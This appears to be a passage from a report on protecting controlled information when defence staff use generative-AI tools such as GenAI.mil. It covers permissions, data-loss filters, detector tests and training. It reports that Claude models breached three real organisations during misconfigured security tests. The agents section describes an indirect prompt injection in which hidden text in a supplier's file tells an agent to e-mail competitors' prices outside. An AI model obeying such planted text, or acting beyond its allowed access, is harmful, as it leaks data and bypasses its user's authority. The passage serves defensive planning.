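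The number of agents on the portal has kept growing since June. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a Google-sponsored page, puts the total at more than half a million, with 40,000 created in the first week. Google benefits from a high count, and this one includes agents that people built once and forgot. The total does not show how many agents contain uploaded files or how many people can use each one.

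Forgotten agents may be harder to protect because their makers no longer think about them. A VA official told investigators that the department had too few staff to police its 200,000 sites. The Pentagon would have even less chance of checking half a million agents by hand.

### Default settings

Most people never open a settings menu, so the administrator or supplier who chooses the defaults decides how most of them will use the tool. When GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, a defence official said its version of Gemini appeared to draw on a store of saved web pages unless the user switched this off. Nobody had trained users on the setting, and the official thought the average user "would not know to look". DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) adds that Google's representative supplied a document about how the company curates the index but did not answer specific questions.

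The official complained about accuracy, because military staff who need verifiable sources could unknowingly receive answers based on web pages. Saved pages might protect secrecy better than a live search, because the tool need not send the user's question to an outside site. But the default put outside text into the prompts of people who had not asked for it.

Microsoft chose nearly the opposite defaults for the Pentagon. Copilot became available in the department's IL5 cloud in August 2025 with web search off until an administrator turned it on, but its chat could reach the user's work files and meetings (Carlson, 2025, *New AI capabilities available for Government environments*). Early GenAI.mil's default mainly threatened the quality of answers, while Copilot's default relies on every folder in the organisation having the right permissions.

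Microsoft has since given defence users Copilot Search, which looks across their work content. Jones (2026), writing for Microsoft in *Continuing our momentum*, says the company's careful release process reduces the need for administrators to add controls afterwards. That may be true of controls on where data is stored and which Microsoft employees can reach it, but the process can't correct the permissions on a folder that a captain opened to the whole organisation.

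Some military tools started with narrower access. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) stated that documents in a user's workspace were private unless the user explicitly shared them. The official who criticised GenAI.mil preferred the department's earlier tools, which retrieved only from collections that staff had built or deliberately shared. The Army still takes this approach with Staff Sgt. Star, a chatbot for recruiters that draws on a curated set of approved procedures, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. A recruiter who asks it about a colleague's medical waiver should get nothing, because the collection contains no such file. However, somebody has to choose the documents and keep them up to date.

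### Agents that act on files and systems

An AI agent can do more damage than a search tool because it can send, change or delete things. Users are still strongly tempted to give it wide access, since they want to save time and don't want it to stop every few minutes because it lacks a permission. One agent, built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to the head of the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force.

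A contracting officer who asks an agent to sort supplier proposals might connect his whole mailbox and the shared drive, because that takes one click and he may want them later. The agent only needs to read one folder and write a table. He has misjudged the risk, though nothing goes wrong at first. Professional testers can make a similar mistake. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that misconfigured cybersecurity tests had let its Claude models breach three real organisations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

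The officer has to approve each step his AI agent takes, such as opening a file or saving a draft. By the thirtieth request he is clicking "approve" without reading, a mistake the tool's design makes almost inevitable.

Then he adds a proposal from a company he has never dealt with. Its last page contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI system to e-mail the competing prices to a certain address. A language model receives its user's instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell which parts are commands. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. Ahmadi and colleagues cite a 2023 study that used it successfully against several models, including the one in Microsoft's Bing. They warn that an assistant with access to e-mail might forward all of an executive's messages.

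The attack on the contracting officer would have failed if he had avoided any one of his three mistakes. If he had given the agent access to only one folder, it could not have sent any mail. If he had read the thirty-first request, he would have seen a strange address. If he had kept unknown suppliers' files away from an agent that could see competitors' prices, the text hidden in those files could not have been used to steal the prices. In the log, the theft appears as an authorised officer sending an e-mail from his own account.

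### Reviewing permissions before indexing

The best time to correct permissions is before the software indexes the files, because afterwards a user's question can expose anything shared by mistake. The VA Office of Inspector General recommended removing unauthorised personal information, consolidating sites, and having privacy and security officers routinely review permissions. The department agreed to all six of the office's recommendations in April 2025, but the one on routine reviews was not closed until 17 March 2026, nearly eleven months later. So an organisation that wants to switch on an AI tool next month should probably limit it to a few folders it has already checked.

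Removing excess access is faster if administrators do it centrally. The University of Utah did this for Microsoft 365 on 31 July 2025, according to its *UIT*. No files were deleted, but owners had to grant access again to anyone who still needed it. In a military headquarters, this could cut off a planner in the middle of an operation, and an owner tired of complaints about lost access may open the folder to everyone again. A defence ministry would need to warn owners first and exempt folders in urgent use.

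An example shows what a review can achieve. Eight members of a planning cell need a CUI spreadsheet of spare-part shortages. They keep it in a folder on a base whose network has 12,000 users, and several groups can reach it:

- Everyone on the network can open it through a link that a planner once created.
- The logistics directorate has access to the folder. Its 240 members include the planning cell.
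- A group set up for an old exercise also has access. It has 90 members, 35 of whom are in the logistics directorate.
- Two site administrators, who belong to neither group, can open every file.
- A planner uploaded a copy to a custom assistant and shared it with 60 people. Five are in the planning cell, 15 are elsewhere in logistics, and 40 belong to none of the groups above.

| Step in the review | Who can still reach the contents | People |
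|---|---|---|
| Before the review | Everyone on the network | 12,000 |
| Delete the link | Logistics, exercise group, administrators, users of the assistant | 337 |
| Remove the exercise group | Logistics, administrators, users of the assistant | 282 |
| Replace logistics with the planning cell | Planning cell, administrators, users of the assistant | 65 |
| Delete the copy in the assistant | Planning cell, administrators | 10 |

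After the link is deleted, the total is 240 plus the 55 exercise members from outside logistics, the two administrators and the 40 outsiders who use the assistant. Deleting that link takes seconds and accounts for most of the reduction. The last step is the easiest to miss, because a reviewer who looked only at the folder would report that ten people had access, while another 55 could still ask the assistant about the spreadsheet.

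Before the base had any AI, all 12,000 people could open the file, but few would have found it. The owner might never have noticed the mistake.

### Narrow defaults and shares that expire

Staff start sharing things again as soon as a review ends, so the settings have to limit how much they share. If new links work only for the people the user names, the planner has to deliberately choose to give 12,000 others access. An assistant should also start out private and show its maker a list of the uploaded files when she shares it, which would remind the adjutant that she had uploaded twenty award submissions.

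Administrators also have to review an approval when the supplier changes the product. According to a security company's co-founder cited by MeriTalk, human resources staff at a hospitality business uploaded sensitive records through WhatsApp after the app had added Meta's AI. If an organisation approved an application before it contained an AI tool, staff may not notice that the approval no longer covers what they are doing.

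Expiry dates end access that was appropriate when granted but is no longer needed. If the exercise group's access had ended a month after the exercise, the reviewer would have found 55 fewer people to remove. Owners could renew a share with one click, but if reminders come too often they will renew everything without thinking. Asking for a reason each time would help. Gregory Touhill, a retired Air Force general who directs a cybersecurity centre at Carnegie Mellon University, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that many data owners fail to record who has access to their files and why. He wants independent auditors to check those records regularly.

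### Separate accounts and human approval for agents

An AI agent that works through its user's account can open anything the user can. Giving the agent its own account lets an administrator restrict it to reading one folder, see its actions separately in the log, and switch it off without locking out the user. Touhill similarly recommends that human administrators do their everyday work from a separate account with fewer permissions.

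Giving an agent its own account creates a new risk if several people use that agent. A clerk who cannot open the price file might get its contents by asking an agent that can. The software should therefore let the agent open a file only if both the agent's account and the person asking have permission to open it.

Officials also need to know what the agent connects to. The *United States Marine Corps Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) requires developers to get approval before using government data to create or retrain a model, and the approval covers integration points and interfaces with other systems. An organisation could usefully apply the same rule to an agent that only reads data, because connecting it to a mailbox changes the risk even if the model stays the same. For tools that serve many offices, Ahmadi and colleagues advise separate environments with fewer users,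 which also limits how far a hidden instruction can reach.

Human approval comes last because it works only when the earlier controls have left few decisions to make. If an agent asks permission to open each of 300 files and the officer spends 20 seconds on each request, approving them all takes an hour and forty minutes, and he will stop reading the requests long before the end. The agent should open files in its permitted folder without asking, and stop for approval only before actions that are hard to undo, such as sending mail outside the organisation, deleting records or changing who can open a folder. The request should show the recipient and the attachment, so that he can see the competitors' prices and the unfamiliar address before he approves it.

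## Checking prompts and files automatically

Permissions and approvals control which files a user or an agent can open, but they don't check what the user then types. An organisation needs a data-loss filter to catch a paragraph of CUI before it enters the wrong tool. This software inspects outgoing text and files and reacts to anything that looks protected. Filters catch some kinds of mistake well and others hardly at all, and their false alarms can take up more staff time than the real cases.

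### From the text to a decision

If the logistics officer pastes two pages of her maintenance report into a chatbot and attaches the supporting spreadsheet, the filter first extracts plain text from the attachment. The spreadsheet may have hidden sheets, and scanned pages need character-recognition software to turn them into text. The filter then splits the text into pieces short enough for its detectors.

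Each detector reports what it found and where, usually with a score for how certain the match is. The filter compares the score with a threshold an administrator has chosen and applies the organisation's policy, which may depend on the sender, the destination and the number of matches. The policy might let one office phone number through to GenAI.mil, but it should stop three hundred home addresses from reaching a public site. The filter then carries out the decision and logs it.

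Automatic checks can add a delay too short to notice. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) measured about 20 milliseconds per text for a personal-data detector they built at Cisco, which sells network and security products.

### Markings, patterns and trained classifiers

The simplest detectors look for markings, such as "CUI" in a page header, "(S)" at the start of a paragraph, or a sensitivity label in a file's hidden properties. They are fast, and users can easily see why one flagged something. But if an officer copies two paragraphs from the middle of a page, the header and the file's properties are not included, so a detector that relies on them will miss the text.

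Pattern detectors look for text in a fixed format. An American Social Security number has nine digits, usually in groups of three, two and four, so a short rule can find it. Payment card numbers also have a built-in check. The software doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, adds up all the digits and tests whether the total divides by ten. The number 4111 1111 1111 1111, which programmers use for testing, gives 30 and passes. The check rules out about 90% of random 16-digit numbers.

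Nearby words help with the rest. Hsu and Berlin's rules count that same number as a card number after "My credit card number is" but not after "Your order number is". An organisation can add its own patterns, such as the format of its part numbers.

A trained classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples and gives each new text a score for how likely it is to be sensitive. It can flag a paragraph about a river crossing that has no marking or number in it, if the training examples included similar paragraphs. Lowering the score needed to flag a text makes the classifier catch more sensitive text but flag more harmless text.

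### On the device, on the network or in the AI tool

A filter on the officer's computer can check text when she pastes it, before the browser encrypts it, and stop it from being sent. The organisation has to install the filter on every machine and update it for each new browser and AI application.

A filter at the edge of the office network covers all the computers behind it, but it has to decrypt their traffic to read it. Some applications break when a filter decrypts their traffic, so administrators often exempt them.

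The AI tool can also run its own filter, which can check the model's answer and everything the model receives, including earlier messages and retrieved passages. This makes it the best place to catch a summary that combines harmless facts into something sensitive. But like a model's refusal, the filter acts too late to prevent a spill.

Some commercial filters run in the cloud, so checking a document with them means sending it to an outside service. Dobrovolskyi (2026) points out in *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* that this creates the exposure the check should prevent. This is a reason for a defence ministry to run a model on its own machines. Dobrovolskyi's model runs on a computer with 32 GB of memory.

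### Logging, warning, redacting and blocking

A filter can respond to a match in four ways:

- **Log** the event and let the text through.
- **Warn** the user and let her decide. How much this helps depends on how people react to warnings.
- **Redact** the match, for example by replacing a name with "[NAME]", and send the rest.
- **Block** the text from leaving.

Redacting names works well for a leave roster, because the chatbot can rearrange the dates without them. It does little to protect a paragraph classified Secret, which may still be Secret once the names are removed.

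CISA's alerts detected its acting director's uploads to ChatGPT but did not stop them. ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for people with security clearances, treated the case as a success and wrote that the alerts, audits and reviews had "functioned as designed".

Without the alerts, the agency might never have learned of the uploads, but the files still reached OpenAI. Ensar Seker, the security chief of the company SOCRadar, told ClearanceJobs that after such an upload nobody can fully verify how the service keeps or reuses the data. If the several warnings in one week came from separate uploads, nobody cut off the account after the first one. The analysts who saw the alerts worked for the man whose uploads had triggered them, which may have made them slower to act. A filter set to block the uploads would not have relied on analysts to act against their boss.

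An organisation can respond differently to different kinds of match. It can block text with an explicit Secret marking, where the detector is rarely wrong, and only log a possible phone number. This works only if the filter puts each match in the right category. Hsu and Berlin found that two rival detectors sometimes recognised a number as sensitive but mislabelled it. One took a Hindi speaker's income-tax number for a bank routing code. A filter that blocks tax numbers but only logs bank codes would have let the tax number through.

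### What a filter misses

A detector that looks for classification markings misses unmarked text, and the other kinds often miss it too when someone has retyped it from memory, as the planner did with the Secret paragraph. Only a classifier that recognizes the subject matter might catch such text, and it could not safely be trained on classified examples on an unclassified network.

To check images, a filter depends on character recognition, which works on a clean scan but may fail on handwriting or a map. An office filter does not cover personal phones.

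Filters are usually weaker outside English. On one set of test sentences, Hsu and Berlin's detector found every card, tax and Social Security number that two sets of labels agreed on in English, but only about 65% of those in Hindi and Telugu. Intelligence and liaison staff often work with foreign-language text, so filters may protect them less than other staff.

Most filters miss facts that are sensitive only in combination, because each message passes the check on its own. *CAMP* (2026), a paper on longer conversations, compares four existing tools for masking personal data and finds that all of them work on one message at a time. The Mack Institute at the Wharton business school, writing about military intelligence, concludes that a person will always have to review such combinations.

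The Department of the Air Force left this problem to users of its chatbot NIPRGPT, telling them to "carefully consider the cumulative effect" of what they entered. A filter could help by checking the whole conversation after every message and raising an alert when a unit's name, a future date and a place all appear in it. This rule is simple enough to run on an unclassified network without revealing any particular operation. It would have caught the clerk's leaflet, bus booking and customs form, but it would also flag routine sports trips and training courses.

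### Why most alerts can be false

Most prompts are harmless, so even a filter that rarely errs can produce mostly false alarms. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of prompts that contain protected material, r is the share of those that the filter catches, and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless prompts that it flags. The numerator is the share of all prompts that are correctly flagged, and the denominator adds the share that are falsely flagged.

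Suppose an organisation's staff send 1,000,000 prompts a day. (GenAI.mil averaged roughly 350,000 a day up to May 2026.) If 0.1% of the organisation's prompts are bad, and the filter catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will catch 900 of the 1,000 bad prompts and miss 100. It will also flag 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged prompts that are bad, is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%. These rates are invented.

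At two minutes per alert, analysts would need 363 hours a day, the full working day of about 45 people. More than nine in ten alerts would waste their time. The table shows how changing one input affects these results.

| Share of bad prompts (π) | Share caught (r) | False-alarm rate (f) | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Review, hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 1% | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8% | 363 |
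| 1% | 90% | 1% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 9,900 | 48% | 630 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 1% | 1,000 | 0 | 9,990 | 9% | 366 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 100 | 999 | 47% | 63 |

Catching every bad prompt would barely improve precision (the share of flagged prompts that are bad), but cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth would raise it to almost half. Precision also improves when more prompts are bad, so the same filter may look better in an office where people are more careless. Nobody has published π, the share of prompts that are bad, for a defence force.

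A second check can remove many false alarms before anyone reads them. Hsu and Berlin propose using their small detector first, to scan everything and pass on only the suspicious texts. Dobrovolskyi's language model takes 4.4 seconds per document, so checking a million prompts a day would occupy 51 computers around the clock, but one computer could check the 10,890 alerts in about 13 hours. If this second check cleared 90% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real cases, 855 bad prompts and 999 harmless ones would remain. Precision would be 46%, and review would take 62 hours a day. The second check would also miss 45 bad prompts that the first stage had caught.

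### Tests of detectors for personal data

Most recent public tests concern personal data, which the Navy and the Marine Corps bar from GenAI.mil. Hsu and Berlin's comparison is useful because it limits false alarms first. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations for any one kind of identifier. A filter looking for all twelve kinds could therefore wrongly flag up to 1.2% of conversations, close to the hypothetical 1% used above.

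They then ran the detectors on two collections of artificial text. On one, their own detector found 92% of Social Security numbers and a larger model from NVIDIA found 49%. When they scored the same results against the collection's original labels, the figures fell to 24% and 13%. The original labels had counted bare strings of characters as identifiers, such as "YV9022888" in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", which was labeled a passport number.

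Hsu and Berlin had relabelled the text with a language model that followed their own definitions. When two other language models judged a sample of the disputed cases, their judgments matched the new labels about 70% of the time. A buyer who reads that a filter catches 92% of identity numbers therefore needs to ask what the tester counted as an identity number. OpenAI (2026) had the same problem with Privacy Filter, a detector that anyone can download. When its staff reviewed the detector's apparent errors, many were errors in the test labels.

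Pattern-based tools did badly on harder material. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 artificial records in 25 languages. Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft that relies heavily on patterns, found 7% of the most sensitive items, such as health details and criminal records, and 2% of partial items, such as initials or the last four digits of a number. Two general language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found about three-quarters of the most sensitive items and around 80% of the partial ones. The test covered 51 kinds of information, many of which Presidio hardly recognised, so Presidio would probably do better in an English-speaking office that mainly needs to detect identity numbers.

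Presidio also raises many false alarms on text full of numbers. In transcripts of mathematics tutoring, one version found about 75% of the personal data, but only a quarter of its alerts were correct, according to *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026). Language models given the mathematical context found about as much of the data and raised up to 90% fewer false alarms. Presidio would probably raise many false alarms on maintenance reports too, because they contain many part numbers and measurements.

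Results also vary with the kind of text. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) tested the detector of that name on 32 collections. Its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share caught, was 0.86 on artificial personal data, 0.60 on customer-support messages and 0.46 on medical and legal text. Dates caused 44.5% of its false alarms on a small sample set supplied with the model, according to *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026), so it may raise many false alarms on operations orders, which contain dates in almost every paragraph.

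### Tests of automatic classification

Researchers have few classified texts to test with. Dobrovolskyi notes that nobody may lawfully redistribute collections of leaked passwords and that classified material is by definition unpublished. The best public substitute is WikiLeaks' collection of American diplomatic cables, which officials labelled when they wrote them. The US government has treated leaked cables as still classified, however, so its staff cannot simply download them to an office computer to repeat a test.

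Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, sorted 16,000 of these cables into sensitive and non-sensitive. A simple model based on word frequencies was right 99% of the time on the raw text. Many cables still contained markings such as "(S)", and after the researchers removed these, accuracy fell to 86%. The lower figure is the relevant one when a planner retypes a paragraph without its markings.

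The best model in that test was BERT, a language model from 2018, which caught 87% of the sensitive cables. Based on the published figures, it also appears to have flagged about 8% of the harmless ones. If a filter with these rates checked a million prompts a day and 0.1% of them were sensitive, it would raise about 80,000 false alarms daily, and about one alert in a hundred would be correct.

The researchers also counted cables marked "for official use only" as non-sensitive. A filter trained on their data would learn to let through the kind of file that CISA's acting director uploaded.

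A follow-up paper, *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khan and colleagues, 2026), dealt with long cables, since BERT had read only the beginning of each. The new system reads the beginning and the end, and sends some disputed long cables to a second language model. It caught 93.5% of the sensitive cables, but it also flagged about 11% of the harmless ones. Its core classifier was often as confident when wrong as when right, so an organisation that sent only the doubtful cases to a human reviewer would miss many errors.

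| Test | Texts | Sensitive texts caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* | Nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s | 90% | Under 11% |
| Zainab and colleagues, August 2026 | 16,000 leaked cables without markings | 87% | About 8% |
| Zainab and colleagues, September 2026 | The same 16,000 cables | 93.5% | About 11% |
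| Dobrovolskyi, own model | 1,000 artificial documents, 100 of them confidential | 100% of the confidential ones | 2% |

The 2026 results are not clearly better than the 2016 result, although the cables differ and no cable study used the largest current models. Neither 2026 cable study tested whether a model can tell Confidential from Secret, which a tool that assigns classification levels would have to do.

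Dobrovolskyi's figures look much better but are weaker evidence. He wrote the test documents and built the training data himself, and a language model generated more than half of the training data. Two reviewers rechecked a sample of 200 documents and found mistakes in his labels. After correction, the model's accuracy on the sample was 91%, compared with 95% on the full test. His comparison with commercial models is still a useful warning, because four of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, wrongly flagged between 22% and 63% of the safe documents. However, they had received only written instructions, while he had trained his own model for the task, and newer models may do better.

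His 48 patterns caught none of the confidential documents. He describes them as covering things like card numbers and access keys, so this result is weak evidence about how a filter that also looks for markings would perform.

The State Department has reported the most favourable government result. It trained a model on past decisions to decide whether to declassify cables from 1997, and an official put the model's accuracy at 97%, according to ExecutiveGov's *Eric Stein Says State Department Used AI, Machine Learning in Declassification Pilot*. People took part in the review throughout. Accuracy can mislead here, because if 95% of the cables were fit for release, a program that released everything would be 95% accurate.

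Official labels are also a doubtful standard to measure against. The National Security Archive, a research institute that campaigns for the release of government records, wrote that an independent panel overrules agencies' declassification decisions 70% of the time. People appeal the decisions they find most doubtful, so the rate for all decisions is probably much lower. Still, a model trained on officials' decisions learns their mistakes too, and it may learn one reviewer's habits. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (2026), on the release of government documents, cites results in which performance changed when the training documents came from a different reviewer or office.

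Deputy Secretary Feinberg's pilot could test such tools on real classified documents inside classified networks. The Pentagon might not publish the error rates, because they would show an opponent what the tools miss.

### What the rules require, and the cost to privacy

American rules require agencies and contractors to monitor their systems, but most were written before chatbots. The White House's 2012 standards on insider threats require agencies to monitor what users do on classified networks, and cleared employees must acknowledge that monitoring can cover unclassified networks too. NIST SP 800-171 requires contractors that hold CUI to keep logs that can trace actions to individual users. Neither set of rules mentions prompts, so an organisation can comply by recording who used a chatbot and when, without a filter that inspects the text.

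NIPRGPT's users had to accept a notice that the government "routinely intercepts and monitors communications" on the system, may seize stored data at any time, and may use it for any authorised purpose. The Air Force logged and audited all interactions. It listed automated alerts for logs, vulnerabilities and configuration, but did not mention checking prompts for the personal and export-controlled data that it barred. It may have had such a check without disclosing it, because it treated the details of its security as controlled unclassified information.

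The notice's one exception was that users did not consent to investigators searching the content of privileged communications with lawyers, psychotherapists or clergy. But the filter has to scan a message before anyone can know that the exception might apply. If an airman who expects this protection asks a chatbot to improve a letter to his divorce lawyer, the filter still scans the letter, and an analyst may read it too if it contains his Social Security number.

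False alarms make this worse. In the first example above, analysts open 9,990 harmless prompts every day, some of them about a colleague's health, debts or complaints about a commander. Staff who learn this may start asking such questions on their phones, and perhaps doing their work there too. An organisation can reduce the intrusion by showing the analyst only the matched words at first and hiding the sender's name until the match looks real.

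The filter's own log is also a security risk if it copies each flagged passage. It then gathers sensitive material in one place, and a Secret paragraph copied into a log on an unclassified server is another spill. Recording only the type of match and its location avoids this, but the analyst then has to open the original chat to judge the alert.

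## Training users and warning them

A filter usually misses an unmarked paragraph that a planner retypes from memory, so the planner has to notice the problem herself. The Defense Department gave more than a million people a chatbot before it had taught most of them what to look for. The evidence on whether teaching them would have helped is mixed.

### The launch of GenAI.mil as users described it

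On 9 December 2025, defence staff logged on to their work computers and saw a pop-up with the GenAI.mil logo, a slogan about innovation, a link and the line "I want YOU to use AI". A senior Army official told DefenseScoop that people in the official's office wondered whether someone had hacked their computers. Their suspicion was sensible, because the department's own cybersecurity course warns staff about phishing, and an unexpected message urging them to follow a link resembles it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth confirmed that day that the platform was genuine, and told staff that AI should be in their "battle rhythm every single day".

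A week later, DefenseScoop's sources said the Pentagon had not released a comprehensive guide or formal training, only a ban on uploading personal data. The War Department had written in its launch release that it was providing free training for all employees. Both accounts could be true if the sessions existed but few people had heard of them. A senior enlisted leader in an Air Force unit said he had received an unexpected e-mail telling him to use the tool, and he decided not to until someone explained which tasks it was for. A reservist found policies and terms of use on the site, but thought users had to work out the rest themselves.

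These interviews were few and mostly anonymous, so they don't show how many people lacked training, but they do show what habits new users brought with them. Some had only used public chatbots, where different rules apply. Tyler Saltsman, an Army veteran whose company EdgeRunner AI builds rival systems for the military, said people naturally paste in too much context, including planning details and internal e-mails, to get a better answer. Saltsman has a commercial interest, but the temptation is real, because adding context usually improves the answer at once and the user doesn't see the risk.

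### Training since the launch

DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 50,000 people had signed up for training and there was a waiting list. That was about one in thirty of the 1.5 million users that Under Secretary Emil Michael claimed. He played down the gap by saying that the same rules applied to staff's web browsers. But people mostly use a browser to read, whereas using a chatbot means sending it their own text.

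Staff seem to have wanted the training. At Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma, two breakout sessions of an AI workshop filled past capacity, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd*. The sessions covered prompt-writing, agents and how models behave. The Ritz Herald's *War Department Adds ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil Platform* (2026) reports that by the end of August the department offered free live and on-demand courses for each of the three products on the portal. These courses may well explain what users must keep out of a prompt, but their public descriptions focus on getting good results.

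The Air Force had promoted a more promising approach eight months before the launch. *Tailoring generative AI* (Hawkins, 2025) describes plans for training suited to each person's role. A personnel clerk mostly needs to learn about health data and home addresses, and a planner about combinations of dates and places.

### What is mandatory

Everyone on the department's networks must take one course, the Cyber Awareness Challenge. It takes about an hour online, and its purpose is "to influence behavior", according to the DoD Cyber Exchange's *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2025*. Officials voted on the changes for the 2026 edition in February 2025, according to the Department of War's *DoD 8140 Readiness Bulletin* (2025). That was ten months before GenAI.mil opened, and the changes highlighted in the bulletin do not mention AI. People who have taken the course before can skip a module if they answer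 its questions correctly.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025), part of the US Congress' annual defence authorisation act, requires the defence department's mandatory cybersecurity training to cover the "unique cybersecurity challenges posed by the use of artificial intelligence" by 18 December 2026. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the department 180 days to write an AI security policy that includes training requirements for its workforce. The section also required a report to Congress by 31 August 2026 on, among other things, the risks of authorised and unauthorised AI software.

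The department could meet both training requirements without helping the logistics officer much. Section 1512 calls for staff who can identify vulnerabilities specific to AI, and a module on hidden instructions in documents would qualify without teaching anyone what to leave out of a prompt. Vincent (2026) reports in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* that the Pentagon announced more AI training in November, but for its cybersecurity specialists.

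While Congress was adding material to the course, the department was requiring people to take it less often. Ten weeks before the launch, Hegseth signed the Department of War's *Reduction of Mandatory Training Requirements to Restore Mission Focus* (2025), in which he told officials to require less frequent training on cybersecurity and CUI, and to drop Privacy Act training from the list of courses common to all troops. The timing was poor, because GenAI.mil's users need to recognise both CUI and personal data.

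The services then set different intervals. In February 2026 the U.S. Army's *Amendment to Army Policy on Privacy and Cybersecurity Training Frequency* reduced cybersecurity and privacy training to once every five years for soldiers and civilian staff. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon eyes 3-year cyber training requirement, overriding new Army policy* reports that the Pentagon soon moved toward a three-year interval for troops, and that an Army spokesman said the service would follow the new guidance once it was final.

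On 31 August, the U.S. Navy began requiring its military personnel to take the training course every three years, under its *Modification to NAVADMIN 084/26* (2026). Its civilians and contractors must still take the course every year, which the Navy says federal information-security law requires. If the Navy is right about the law, the Army's five-year interval for civilians is hard to justify.

A longer interval between courses also delays new material. A sailor who took the course in August 2026 doesn't have to repeat it until August 2029. If the department adds the AI material just before its December deadline, he may not see it for nearly three years.

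Commanders are supposed to fill the gap by deciding what extra training their units need. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, doubts that infantry and armour units will do this extra training. "If you have extra training time, you usually apply it to your primary mission," he said in DefenseScoop's *Commanders now responsible for cybersecurity training after Army cuts online course requirement* (2026). Commanders also change posts more often than every five years, so a unit may lose its extra training when a new commander takes over.

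### Making a prompt safe

A course on what to enter into AI tools should teach people to recognise unmarked sensitive content, remove details the tool does not need, choose the right tool, and report errors. Practising on their own work would probably teach them more than reading definitions.

Suppose a lieutenant who looks after the power supply on a base uses GenAI.mil for help with an e-mail to a supplier. The table shows three versions of her prompt, all with invented details.

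| Version | Prompt | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Write a firm e-mail to Corvane Power. Sgt Dana Holt had knee surgery on 3 March, so nobody at Camp Ellery can certify our six generators. From the 14th the air-defence radar there will run on one power source for nine days. We need their technician by the 10th. | Health data, and a military weakness with its place and dates |
| Half corrected | Write a firm e-mail to a supplier. [Name] had knee surgery, so nobody at [base] can certify our six generators. The air-defence radar will run on one power source for nine days. We need their technician by [date]. | The weakness is still there |
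| Safe | Write a firm e-mail asking a supplier to send a technician to inspect some generators sooner than planned. Ask for confirmation within two working days. Leave blanks for names, place and dates. | Nothing |

The sergeant's surgery is easy to recognize as off-limits, because the Navy and the Marine Corps explicitly bar health data from the platform. The sentence about the radar is harder to judge. An opponent could learn from it when and where the radar is easiest to knock out, but the lieutenant may have put it together herself from a maintenance schedule and a sick note, in which case no document would mark it as sensitive. She can't know whether it is classified, so she should treat it as classified until a security officer tells her otherwise.

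Many people would stop at the half-corrected version because they think removing names makes a text safe. But her account and the rest of her chat history may still identify the base, and colleagues could easily guess which sergeant had the operation.

She writes the safe version by starting with what the model needs for the e-mail (the request, the tone and the deadline for a reply) instead of deleting words from her notes. She can fill in the blanks in her e-mail program, but she should leave out the surgery and the radar there too, because the supplier doesn't need to know about either. She should still use the approved tool, in case she reveals too much in a follow-up question.

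This method fails when the answer depends on the sensitive detail. If she wants advice on keeping that radar running on one power source, no harmless version of the prompt will produce a useful answer. She needs an engineer with the right clearance, or a tool on a classified network.

If a user has already sent an unsafe prompt, starting a new chat with a better one does not undo it. She should tell the security office, and a training course can at least make sure that she has its number and knows what to say.

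### A trial of phishing training

Few controlled trials have tested training on what to enter into a chatbot, and no defence force appears to have published one. The closest large trial concerns phishing, in which attackers send e-mails that trick people into clicking a harmful link. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports on ten fake phishing campaigns sent to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a US health system, over eight months. Some employees who clicked received a short lesson, in one of several forms chosen at random, and others received none.

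Trained employees failed the phishing tests only about 1.7 percentage points less often on average than untrained ones. Three-quarters of the employees shown a lesson spent a minute or less on it. Employees who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fall for a later e-mail, but they had chosen to finish it, so they may have been more careful to begin with. The content of the e-mail mattered far more than training. About 31% of recipients clicked on one about a supposed change to the vacation policy, but fewer than 2% clicked on one asking them to update their Outlook password.

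The researchers also found no significant link between how recently employees had taken the compulsory annual course and whether they clicked. This supports a claim by Leonel Garciga, then the Army's chief information officer, who told DefenseScoop that the Army had found no difference in cybersecurity outcomes between annual training and "other less burdensome forms of awareness". He published no data. Neither finding shows that people can do without training, because the health system's staff had all been expected to take the course at some point and Garciga was comparing one kind of training with another.

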